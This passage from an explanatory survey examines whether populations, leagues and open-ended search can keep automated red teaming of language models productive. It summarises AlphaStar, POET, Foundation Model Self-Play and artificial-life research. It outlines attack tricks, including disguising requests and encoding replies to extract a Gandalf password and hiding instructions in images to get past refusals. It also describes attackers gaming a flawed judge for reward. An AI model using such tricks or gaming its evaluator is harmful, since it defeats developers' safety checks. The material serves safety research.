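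"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proves that very long cycles of strategies exist in many games. The proof relies on players sending each other messages through their early moves. If each player can send *n* bits of information while a win and a loss are both still possible, there can be 2^*n* strategies that each begin by announcing their own number. Each pair then uses a fixed table to look up which of them should win, and they play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle through all the strategies. In Go, players could send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, which gives a cycle of at least 2^1,000 strategies. Nobody would play Go this way, and the theorem does not show that training falls into such cycles.

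Czarnecki and colleagues tested for the predicted shape in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players of varied strength. All nine had roughly the predicted shape. Some games that theorists invented for study did not, and in one of those the cycles kept growing as skill increased.

The spinning-top shape explains why a small population can get stuck. Suppose rock, paper and scissors stand for three styles at the same skill level. A newcomer can beat a population of only rock by playing paper, without being more skilled. But if the population contains all three styles, a newcomer must come from a higher skill level to beat every member. A population needs the most members to cover all the styles at intermediate skill levels, where the spinning top is widest.

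Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by starting with the weakest players and repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the population on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest player that qualified. Small populations kept cycling. Above a critical size, which differed between games, populations reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments.

If red teaming has the same spinning-top shape, which these experiments do not test, two or three rivals would be too few for a moderately robust defender, and each retraining could replace one weakness with another. Starting with a stronger defender would reduce the number of rivals needed, because there are fewer competing styles at higher skill levels.

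### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league with 12 learning agents, all of which began by imitating human games. The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league as permanent opponents. Training lasted 44 days and created almost 900 players.

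According to DeepMind, even fictitious self-play had not produced strong agents, and the key idea was that some agents should not try to beat everyone. A player who wants to improve may ask a friend to practise one strategy against them. Others may find the friend easy to beat, but the friend still exposes a flaw in the player's game. In AlphaStar's league, agents called exploiters played the friend's role.

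| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Purpose | Beat every player | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | Current main agents and frozen players of every type | Current main agents, with some older copies while the exploiter is losing badly | Frozen players of every type |
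| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion training steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation-trained starting point | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after every copy |

Resets let an exploiter look for a new weakness without being tied to the last one it found. They also make it routine to test for mode collapse with a fresh attacker. The frozen copies preserve each exploit, so a main agent can't safely forget how to defend against it.

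Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and half on a weighted selection of all past players. The remaining 15% went to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they could no longer beat, or to more self-play if there were none. The weighted selection, which Vinyals and colleagues call prioritised fictitious self-play, favours opponents that often beat the learner. If the learner wins a fraction *x* of its games against an opponent, that opponent's weight is

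f(x) = (1 − x)^*p*,

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 2 and three opponents, against which the learner's win rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. They add up to 0.90, which gives the shares in the third column below.

| Learner's win rate | Share with equal weights | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
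|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows an alternative that favours opponents near the learner's level. The league used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents, because an agent learns little from losing every game to a much stronger player.

Weighting opponents by (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against each one, has the greatest advantage over equal weights when an exploit is rare. In a league of 900 players, for example, the learner might always beat 899 and usually lose to one. With equal weights, it would meet that opponent in about 0.1% of its games, so the losses would barely affect its training. With (1 − x)², the other 899 get zero weight, and the learner plays the exploiter every time.

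### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in shorter experiments on one map with one race. They rated the strength of the main agents and measured relative population performance, which compares whole leagues when each plays its best mixture of members. This second measure shows how easy a league is to exploit.

| Members of the league | Rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
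|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| All three types | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, and they had a much larger effect on the league as a whole than on the main agents' ratings.

A separate comparison without exploiters shows how a rating alone can hide cycling. Agents trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of agents that also played prioritised games against past versions. But the self-play agents' win rate against their most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that used both methods. Fictitious self-play with equal weights caused little forgetting, but its agents reached only 1143.

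Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles in the full league, meaning trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. They counted about 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 with only main agents, a ratio of about 15,000 to 1. Three-quarters of the learning agents were exploiters, but if all agents had left the same number of copies, that would account for a ratio of only about 63 to 1. The exploiters kept producing lopsided strategies, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

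The main exploiters also became less successful over time, and the main agents did better against test opponents not used in their training. Together these results suggest that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters' decline alone would be weak evidence, because exploiters can also fail when they are poorly trained.

On Battle.net, the game's official online service, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Agents that only imitated people ranked above 84%. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that, because these games were anonymous and the opponents varied, they did not directly measure whether someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of its weaknesses, and later studies of league-trained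 agents have found others.

The league also relied on human data to find its strategies. In the shorter experiments, agents without human data reached a rating of only 149. StarCraft offers about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and DeepMind says even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. Attackers built on language models start with a lot of such knowledge from their training text, but they may also inherit its limits.

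### Population-based training

A system can train a population without being a league. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, such as the size of each update. Many networks train in parallel with different settings. At intervals, a poorly performing network copies both the weights and the hyperparameters of a better one. It then changes the hyperparameters, typically multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training.

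This gradually reduces variety. In the two runs whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues published, all the final networks descended from a single starting network. They attribute this partly to the method being greedy, meaning that it always moves towards whatever is doing well now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) adds that this greediness can hurt performance later in training. A league instead stores its losers, in case a strategy that loses to most players turns out to beat an important one.

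DeepMind combined population-based training with competition in a capture-the-flag version of the video game Quake III Arena (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). It trained 30 agents on randomly generated maps, with teammates and opponents of similar skill drawn from the current population. Agents that were clearly weaker than a rival copied its network, its hyperparameters and the internal rewards it assigned to events such as picking up a flag. The population included no exploiters, and agents did not train against a permanent collection of old opponents.

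The agents beat strong human players, but in an additional test, two professional games testers found a weakness that the population had not exposed. The testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours of practice, they could win consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating to avoid those routes. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of games. The testers were in effect acting as a main exploiter, with a fixed target and time to study it. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation of their method.

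### From game players to attackers and defenders

Each part of AlphaStar's league has a plausible counterpart in failure discovery.

| Part of the league | Counterpart in red teaming | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | The defender in training | Has to withstand old attacks as well as new ones |
| Main exploiter | An attacker that trains against the latest defender | Finds weaknesses that the last round of retraining left or created |
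| League exploiter | An attacker that trains against all stored defenders | Finds weaknesses that no round of retraining has removed |
| Frozen copies | Stored attackers and defenders | Reveal when an old failure has returned |
| Reset | A new attacker that starts from the original language model | Gives neglected kinds of attack another chance |
| Weighted opponent selection | More training against attackers that still succeed | Stops common, easy attacks from crowding out rare ones |

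Ma and colleagues' system, which stores populations of attackers and defenders, already has several of these parts. Experiments on language models are needed to determine whether such populations prevent mode collapse in them.

The analogy with StarCraft is weakest where it relies on symmetry, because any StarCraft agent can play any other but an attacker cannot play another attacker. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude games with such different roles from their theory, though PSRO itself can handle them. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes a form of PSRO in which each side has its own pool of strategies and trains new ones against a mixture from the other side's pool. Czarnecki and colleagues instead make uneven games symmetric by having each player take both sides in turn. In red teaming, every player would then be a pair made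 up of an attacker and a defender. A strong attacker could raise the pair's combined score enough to hide a weak defender, which is what developers need to know about.

Red teaming also lacks an exact win condition. A StarCraft player loses when all its buildings are gone, which the game program can check without error. A judge of harmful answers makes mistakes, and the league's rules would amplify them. Suppose an attacker finds a kind of harmless reply that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. If all the stored defenders give such replies, a league exploiter will appear to have found a weakness that they all share. If the current defender seems to withstand this attacker only 20% of the time, and two others 50% and 90% of the time, then under squared weighting it will play 71% of its training games against a failure that does not exist. The system would need to check each exploit with a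 different judge or a person before storing it.

The theory's measure of variety also differs from the one a red team would use. Balduzzi and colleagues deliberately count strategies as different only if their results differ, so a second copy of scissors adds no variety to a population. Suppose one attacker succeeds through fictional framing and another through a rare language, and both beat exactly the same defenders equally often. The second attacker is redundant by their measure, even though a developer would have two failure modes to fix.

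## The case for open-ended evolution

Archives and leagues search within a problem that people have set. Rainbow Teaming fills a grid that its designers defined, and AlphaStar's exploiters can find new strategies only for StarCraft. Advocates of open-ended evolution argue that any fixed problem eventually limits what a search can discover, even if its solutions are varied. They want the process to generate new problems as it runs and to keep revising its criteria for which problems are interesting.

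Open-ended algorithms are modeled on natural evolution. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* points out that evolution produced both tall trees, which created the problem of reaching high leaves, and giraffes, which were one solution. The paper also argues that changing only the opponents is not enough. No amount of competition at Go will produce a system that can write poetry, because the game stays the same. Red teaming has the same problem. Even an endless supply of new defenders would not have lifted Tava's limit of one short message per attack, because somebody, or some part of the system, would have had to change the rules.

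### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. Their definition uses the observer's prediction error. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting the system's product number T after studying the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

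- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, an observer predicts better the more they study, but if they stop studying, they will always meet something harder to predict later. In an invented example, a red team keeps sending a developer confirmed failures, and the developer tries to predict each one beforehand. The table gives the developer's prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1.

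| Failures studied so far | Error on failure 20 | Error on failure 30 | Error on failure 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why both conditions matter. If it shows random static, a viewer soon learns the pattern of the noise and has nothing left to learn. If it keeps jumping between unrelated channels, it stays surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. An attacker in mode collapse is like the static, because a developer who has read fifty of its attacks can predict the rest. A search that keeps finding unexplained strings of characters is like the changing channels. Failures with an identifiable cause can meet both conditions, since understanding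 one helps the developer anticipate others.

Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. A new aircraft design may be novel and learnable for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar to an advanced alien. Open-endedness also depends on what the observer tries to predict, such as whether an attack will succeed or why. Like the descriptor in an archive, this choice affects what counts as novel.

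Real systems may be open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. They call it open-ended with a time horizon of about one month, because its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. In practice, a red team needs to know how long a search will keep producing failures that developers can learn from.

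### Minimal-criterion coevolution

A simple way to make a program invent problems is to evolve them alongside their solutions. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) did this with populations of mazes and simulated robots, each robot steered by a small neural network. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. These pass-or-fail conditions are the minimal criteria. The system did not rank the robots, reward novelty or keep an archive, yet one run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes, and the mazes became more complex.

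The criterion stops the mazes from becoming impossible, but it does not reward robots for improving on a maze they can already solve. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* notes that the method also discards any maze that no current robot can solve, even if a robot could learn to solve it with a little training. Difficulty can therefore grow only by drift. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) studied how strict to make such a criterion in simulated worlds.

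### POET

The POET algorithm replaces the single pass mark with a band of difficulty and trains an agent on each problem. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A few numbers describe each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the size and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. The agents are small neural networks that control the walker's legs. A score of 230 or more at the far end of the course counts as solving it, and a fall costs 100 points. The algorithm starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, and repeats these steps:

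1. Find the courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200. Make up to 512 changed copies of them by raising or lowering some of their numbers.
2. Test each copy with the agent from its parent course. Keep the copy only if the score is between 50 and 300, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial.
3. Rank the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance from a course's numbers to those of the five most similar current or past courses.
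4. Take the most novel courses first. Try every current agent on each one, along with a version of that agent that has had one training step there, and pair the course with the best performer. Check the difficulty band again before admitting the course.
5. Remove the oldest courses if there are more than the system can hold, which was 20 in the main experiments.
6. Train every agent on its own course. At intervals, try all the other agents there too, and replace the resident if another does better.

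Creating new courses took place only at intervals as well, so agents had time to improve.

Steps 4 and 6 transfer skills between problems. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. POET put a copy on a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. POET later moved the upright agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of computation, and 3,000 more rounds of training did not get it to stand.

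The researchers then tried to solve some of POET's courses directly. They trained new agents from scratch with the same learning algorithm, five times per course. On five courses that POET had solved, the best scores from this direct training were between 13.6 and 39.6, below the pass mark of 230. Many of these agents learned to stop in front of an obstacle because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

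Making the course gradually harder helped, but with the same computing budget as POET, this method often solved courses only at the lowest of three difficulty levels and fell well short at the two higher ones. These comparisons favour POET, because the researchers picked courses that POET had already solved. Switching off transfer is a fairer test. Three runs without transfer solved no courses at the highest difficulty level, while all three normal runs did. In the normal runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a resident agent succeeded.

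POET's problem space is small. Gaps and stumps have a maximum size and the walker's body never changes, so Hughes and colleagues expect progress to stop once an agent can handle every possible terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up that aimed at unbounded invention, also says that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Artificial life has faced similar limits. In 2016, Soros and colleagues wrote that no artificial world had matched the explosion of complexity seen on Earth.

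### What would play the part of an obstacle course

In red teaming, the counterpart of an obstacle course could be a test setting, which specifies the conversation length, the defender's tools, the documents it reads and the rule for deciding that it has failed. A program could change one of these at a time and keep the new setting only if current attackers succeed in, say, 2% to 50% of tries. It would then try every stored attacker in every new setting. An attack that rarely works in a short chat might work well when the defender also has to summarise a long document.

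A system could change opponents and environments together. Samvelyan's MAESTRO does this when training agents for two-player games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments where the learner falls far short of the best achievable score. In a shooting game and a racing game, the opponent and the environment that looked hardest on average did not form the hardest pair. A red team that picked the strongest attacker and the riskiest environment separately could likewise miss the riskiest combination.

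### Language models as mutation operators

POET can change a course by adding 0.2 to the height of a stump, but random changes to text or code usually break it. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) reports this problem in Car Tag, a game where a fast pursuer that cannot turn sharply chases a slower, more agile evader. Each player is a program. Generic random edits to these programs produced none that ran. With edits designed by hand for this game, about half ran, but they had almost no variety. After 100,000 iterations, the pursuers filled 4 cells and the evaders 2 of a 625-cell map of program types.

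When a language model wrote the changes, 250 programs per side were enough to produce simple rules, tree search, statistical forecasts of the opponent's position and programs that learned during play. A language model can make a large change to a program without breaking it because it was trained on many programs written by people. Hughes and colleagues think such models can handle both parts of evolution, proposing variations and selecting the ones worth keeping.

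They also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended by itself, because an observer who could model the dataset would eventually stop being surprised. A model might overcome this limit by recombining ideas in its prompt, if something outside the model checks whether the results are valid. In red teaming, the defender's actual response can provide much of that check.

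### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A program that invents problems can produce endless trivial ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is learnable and technically new, so a robot rewarded for learning or novelty may never move on to other tasks. The paper argues that every hand-written formula for interestingness can be exploited in this way, and that language models can judge better because they are trained on text in which people constantly discuss what they find interesting or dull.

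Their system first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which others would be interesting to learn. The system multiplies the sampling weight of each task the model judges boring by 0.001. A boring task with four times the learning progress of an interesting one would therefore be sampled 1/250 as often.

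One test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a different number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Across their experiments, agents learned better with the language model's advice than with random task selection or learning progress alone. But the boring tasks in Crafter were easy to recognise because they differed from the interesting ones only in a number. Deciding whether two successful attacks exploit the same weakness is harder. A language model can probably recognise that claiming to be a nurse and claiming to be a pharmacist are the same trick, but it may also dismiss an odd result that doesn't resemble anything people have called interesting.

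### Foundation Model Self-Play

Dharna and colleagues combined these ideas with self-play. A language model writes programs for two competing sides, receives their results, and writes new ones. They compared three variants with a baseline in which the model received no results.

| Method | What the model tries to write | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Self-Play | A program that performs better | One current program per side |
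| Novelty-Search Self-Play | A program of a new kind | Every program that the model judges new, however badly it plays |
| Quality-Diversity Self-Play | A program of a new kind | Every program judged new, plus better versions of existing kinds |
| No-feedback baseline | Another program, given only the previous one | One current program per side |

Quality-Diversity Self-Play resembles MAP-Elites but has no preset grid. It decides whether to keep a program as follows:

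1. Pick a stored program from each side and let them play.
2. Show the language model both programs, the result and some stored programs similar to the one from the side it is writing for. Ask it for something interestingly new, and have it fix any bugs.
3. Convert the new program into an embedding of 64 numbers and retrieve its nearest neighbours from the archive.
4. Ask the language model whether the new program really differs from those neighbours.
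5. If it does, store it. If not, play both the new program and its single nearest neighbour against the opposing archive, and keep the better one.

The embedding only finds candidates for comparison. The language model makes the decision, so it can recognise a difference that no designer listed. But it judges the text of the programs, and two programs that look different may exploit the same weakness.

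In Car Tag, the two variants that sought novelty covered more program types than the other methods. Quality-Diversity Self-Play also had the highest average score for variety and quality combined, but its lead was statistically clear only for evaders. The researchers measured variety with the same embedding model that the search used to find neighbours, which may have favoured these two variants.

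### The Gandalf password game

Dharna and colleagues next tried their method on a simple red-teaming task adapted from Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera. The defender is GPT-4o-mini with a secret password in its instructions. An attacker is a program that sends one message, reads the reply and makes one guess. It wins if the guess matches the password exactly, so scoring is free of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 300 attackers per run, and each attacker played ten rounds against each of seven defences.

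The search also identified for the model the earliest level that its current attackers failed to beat. The table gives the median final win rate over four runs.

| Level | Protection | Quality-Diversity | Novelty-Search | Vanilla | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, and the model may share the password | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Told not to reveal it on request, but to correct wrong guesses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
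| 3 | Word filter on the reply | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Language model checks the reply | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Word filter on the attacker's message | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 6 | Language model checks the attacker's message | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 7 | All four checks from levels 3 to 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three variants of Foundation Model Self-Play found attacks on levels 1 to 6, and none beat level 7. The baseline scored zero on levels 5 and 6, which Dharna and colleagues take as a sign that the solutions were probably not in Claude's training data. But it may have scored zero only because an attacker needs to know where it is failing. The choice of language model also mattered, since GPT-4o solved much less of the game in an initial experiment. These models are now old, so the level 7 result is better evidence of how the search worked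 than of what current models can do.

The successful attacks mostly used two tricks. Against levels 5 and 6, they disguised the request so that the check on incoming messages did not recognise it, and the reply could then contain the password openly. Against levels 3 and 4, they got the defender to reply in a disguised form that the attacking program could decode, but the request was often easy to recognise. Level 7 required both tricks at once, and no run combined them successfully, even though the archive contained working examples of each.

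Dharna and colleagues give two reasons. The language model would have needed all the relevant attackers in its prompt, but the search filled the prompt with attackers similar to one another. The model would also have had to merge the relevant attackers without breaking any part. A search therefore has to bring distant stepping stones together as well as preserve them. POET's transfers would not fully solve this, since they move a whole agent to a new problem without merging its skills with another agent's.

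### When defence is easier than attack

The researchers also had the system write new defenders. They selected 18 strong attackers, three for each of the six defeated levels, and started the defender search from levels 3 to 6. Each new defender had to answer six harmless questions, including one about Los Angeles traffic, so that it could not win by refusing everything. Within ten iterations, the new defenders had stopped all 18 attackers, even in the no-feedback baseline.

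Dharna and colleagues conclude that automated self-play would probably close weaknesses as soon as it found them. Their test does not fully support this, because the 18 attackers could not adapt to the new defenders. Samvelyan's second search against the retrained Llama 2 showed how much such adaptation can matter. The check for excessive refusal may also have been too lenient. One sample defender blocks any message containing "story", "first" or "answer". As printed, that defender and one other also withhold any reply that contains two neighbouring letters of the password. If the password were "fishbone", they would withhold every reply containing the word "is" or "on".

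If patches do hold, they could help discovery by making old exploits useless and forcing the attacker to look for new ones. But they could also end discovery, because an attacker that loses every game gets no information about which of its ideas came closest to working. Dharna and colleagues list this as a common way for self-play to stagnate. Level 7 had this effect because an attack that passed three of its four checks scored the same as one that passed none.

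One possible remedy is POET's difficulty band, which would exclude level 7 as too hard for now and direct the search to easier variations first. Four checks can form six pairs and four sets of three, which gives ten defences between the single checks and the full set. An attacker that beat a pair of one incoming and one outgoing check would already have combined the two tricks. Dharna and colleagues mention simpler combinations like these as a large space to explore, but they did not test whether they would lead to success on level 7.

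Even those ten defences would only rearrange checks that people had supplied, in a game where the defender can fail only by leaking a password. Foundation Model Self-Play generated new attackers and defenders but left the game itself unchanged. To meet the advocates' standard, it would also have to produce other ways for the defender to fail and a reliable way to check them.

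## The case that search runs out of new failures

Sceptics argue that each automated tournament will run out of new failures to find, even if the AI models still have more. They base this on what attackers already know, how judges err, past results in artificial life research, and the growing resources needed for each new discovery.

### What the attacker already knows

An attacker built on a language model learned its tricks from text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning changes how often the attacker uses each trick, but sceptics doubt that it adds new ones. Ma and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that attackers trained on human strategies and feedback will struggle to surpass human experts.

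Tava's co-training runs fit this argument. The attacker's instructions listed no strategies, so it had to rely on its base model and a verdict of success or failure on each attack. The median success rate in training rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, even as the attacks became less varied. A sceptic would say the attacker learned which familiar tricks worked and dropped the rest.

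The best counterargument is that the defender's responses contain information that was not in the attacker's training text, because text written before a model exists cannot record how that model will respond to a particular attack. A verdict of success or failure adds at most one bit of information, but the full response can also show where an attack went wrong.

A known trick can also expose a new weakness. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes a model that accepted both text and images. It usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions appeared on an image. Writing words on a picture is an old idea, but here it revealed that the model's safety training had not adequately covered images.

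Recombining known tricks also offers more possibilities than it may seem to. Thirty tricks form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Most combinations will be useless, but in another Microsoft operation, the team extracted private user data by chaining several techniques, none of which would have been enough alone. However, people wrote those prompts by hand, and Foundation Model Self-Play never combined the two tricks it needed for level 7. The difficulty of combining inherited knowledge may therefore limit search more than the knowledge itself does.

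### When the judge becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. In red teaming, the measure is the judge's verdict, so an attacker trained on it may learn to fool the judge. Ma and colleagues apply the law to red teaming and warn that attackers may earn rewards with strange strings or ciphertext that do not represent a real threat.

The judge's errors matter more as real failures become rarer. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also flags 2% of harmless replies. The table shows what this judge would record for 100,000 attacks.

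| Real failure rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged replies that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,800 | 85% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

At a real failure rate of 0.1%, the judge raises about 20 false alarms for every real failure. If each flagged reply earns the same reward, about 95% of the attacker's reward comes from false alarms.

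Training the attacker makes this worse. Suppose half of the false alarms occur because the judge flags every news story about a crime. An attacker that learns to ask for such stories can push its recorded success rate towards 100% without finding any real failures. Rewarding variety does not solve the problem, because the attacker can look for different ways to trigger false alarms.

A tournament may therefore still look productive as it runs out of new failures. Each round of retraining lowers the real failure rate, which moves the search down the table, but the judge's error rate stays the same, so the log would still show a steady supply of successes.

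Ma and colleagues reply that Goodhart's law matters less when the defender also learns, because the attacker no longer faces a static target. Training the defender may discourage repetitive attacks, but it doesn't change the judge. In the invented example, the defender would learn to refuse requests for crime news, and the attacker would then exploit another of the judge's mistakes.

Adding a second judge is a more direct remedy. If it also wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, but errs independently of the first judge, rechecking the 2,098 flagged replies leaves 100 real failures and about 40 false alarms. The share of real failures rises from 5% to 71%. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, the share rises only to about 9%. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share that many errors.

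Some failures can be checked exactly, such as whether an attacker guessed a password. For others, the quality of the judge depends on the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judge simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. The models were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, where the team turned to human experts.

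### What happened in artificial life

Researchers in artificial life have tried for decades to build software in which evolution never stops producing new forms. In Tom Ray's Tierra, the organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. Tierra inspired a similar system called Avida. In the early 2000s, Standish wrote in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that both systems produced a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out".

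Standish sorted the organisms from a Tierra run of about 6 billion instructions into 26 types by how they affected one another, then estimated how much of each type's code mattered to its behaviour. Organisms grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but they did not become more complex. The most complex type was an 80-instruction program present at the start, which contained about 70 instructions' worth of information. A 397-instruction program that appeared midway through contained only about 34. Attacks could likewise become longer and more elaborate while exploiting the same weakness.

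A more general test uses evolutionary activity statistics. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used them to compare artificial systems with the fossil record. The researcher chooses which kind of component to track, such as genes or families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Total activity is the sum of the counters of all components still present.

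Some components survive by luck, so researchers also run a "shadow" population. It has births and deaths at the same times as the real one, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Evolution counts as unbounded if both total activity keeps growing beyond what chance would produce and new, useful components keep appearing.

The fossil record passed this test, but Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, failed it. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that Tierra and similar systems also differed from the biosphere on these statistics. Standish judged Avida without using these statistics.

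The first artificial system to pass was Geb, which Channon describes in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. Its agents live on a small grid, and inherited neural networks control how they move, mate and kill. Selection comes entirely from what the agents do to one another.

The pass prompted Channon to look for flaws in the test. The shadow population could drift so far from the real one that comparing them meant little, so Channon reset it to match the real population every 1,000 steps and compared the two component by component. A component that persisted for 900 steps in the real population and 850 in the shadow now scored only 50. Channon also added the median score, since one long-lived component can raise the mean indefinitely. Geb passed the revised test in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population effectively died out or stopped reproducing.

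Geb's success would be of limited use to a red team, because Channon found it practically impossible to identify new behaviours as they emerged. Developers would have the same trouble with a stream of failures they could not understand.

Other researchers doubt that the test captures what they mean by open-ended evolution. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* built toy models to pass it and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that the definition was missing something, though Channon disputes that the models passed. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues say it is fairly easy to build a system that earns the top classification without being open-ended in any interesting sense. They prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, and they reported a consensus in 2019 that nobody was close to building a fully open-ended system.

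*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) similarly states that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) states that researchers still do not fully agree on a definition of open-ended evolution.

*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, March 2026) describes a new system in which agents hunt one another and inherit traits such as speed and lifespan. De Pinho and Sinapayen ran it 20 times for 2 million steps. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. Once they corrected for chance with a shadow population, all 20 runs failed. They judged the curves by eye. They also tracked only genes, and a test that tracked species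 might give a different result. They think no artificial life system has matched the biosphere and it is unclear whether one can, but they find Geb, another such system, encouraging.

Advocates of open-ended search can reply that these systems had simple environments and soon exhausted them. According to Standish, Avida's organisms did become more complex when researchers gave them a series of arithmetic tasks and rewarded success with extra processor time. But a richer environment was not always enough. Ray's team moved Tierra onto a network of computers to exploit the internet's natural complexity, but had not yet seen complexity grow when Standish wrote.

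Red teams also need less than endless evolution. A search is worthwhile if it keeps finding failures until the next model arrives, which then gives the search a new environment. But people build that model, just as people wrote Avida's tasks, so the sceptics are partly right.

Leagues might reduce the need for such help. Channon quotes Stout and Spector, who concluded that lasting innovation requires goals that keep changing while old adaptations remain useful. They called this "a tall order". A league is meant to do something similar by adding new opponents while keeping the old ones.

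### The rising cost of the next bug

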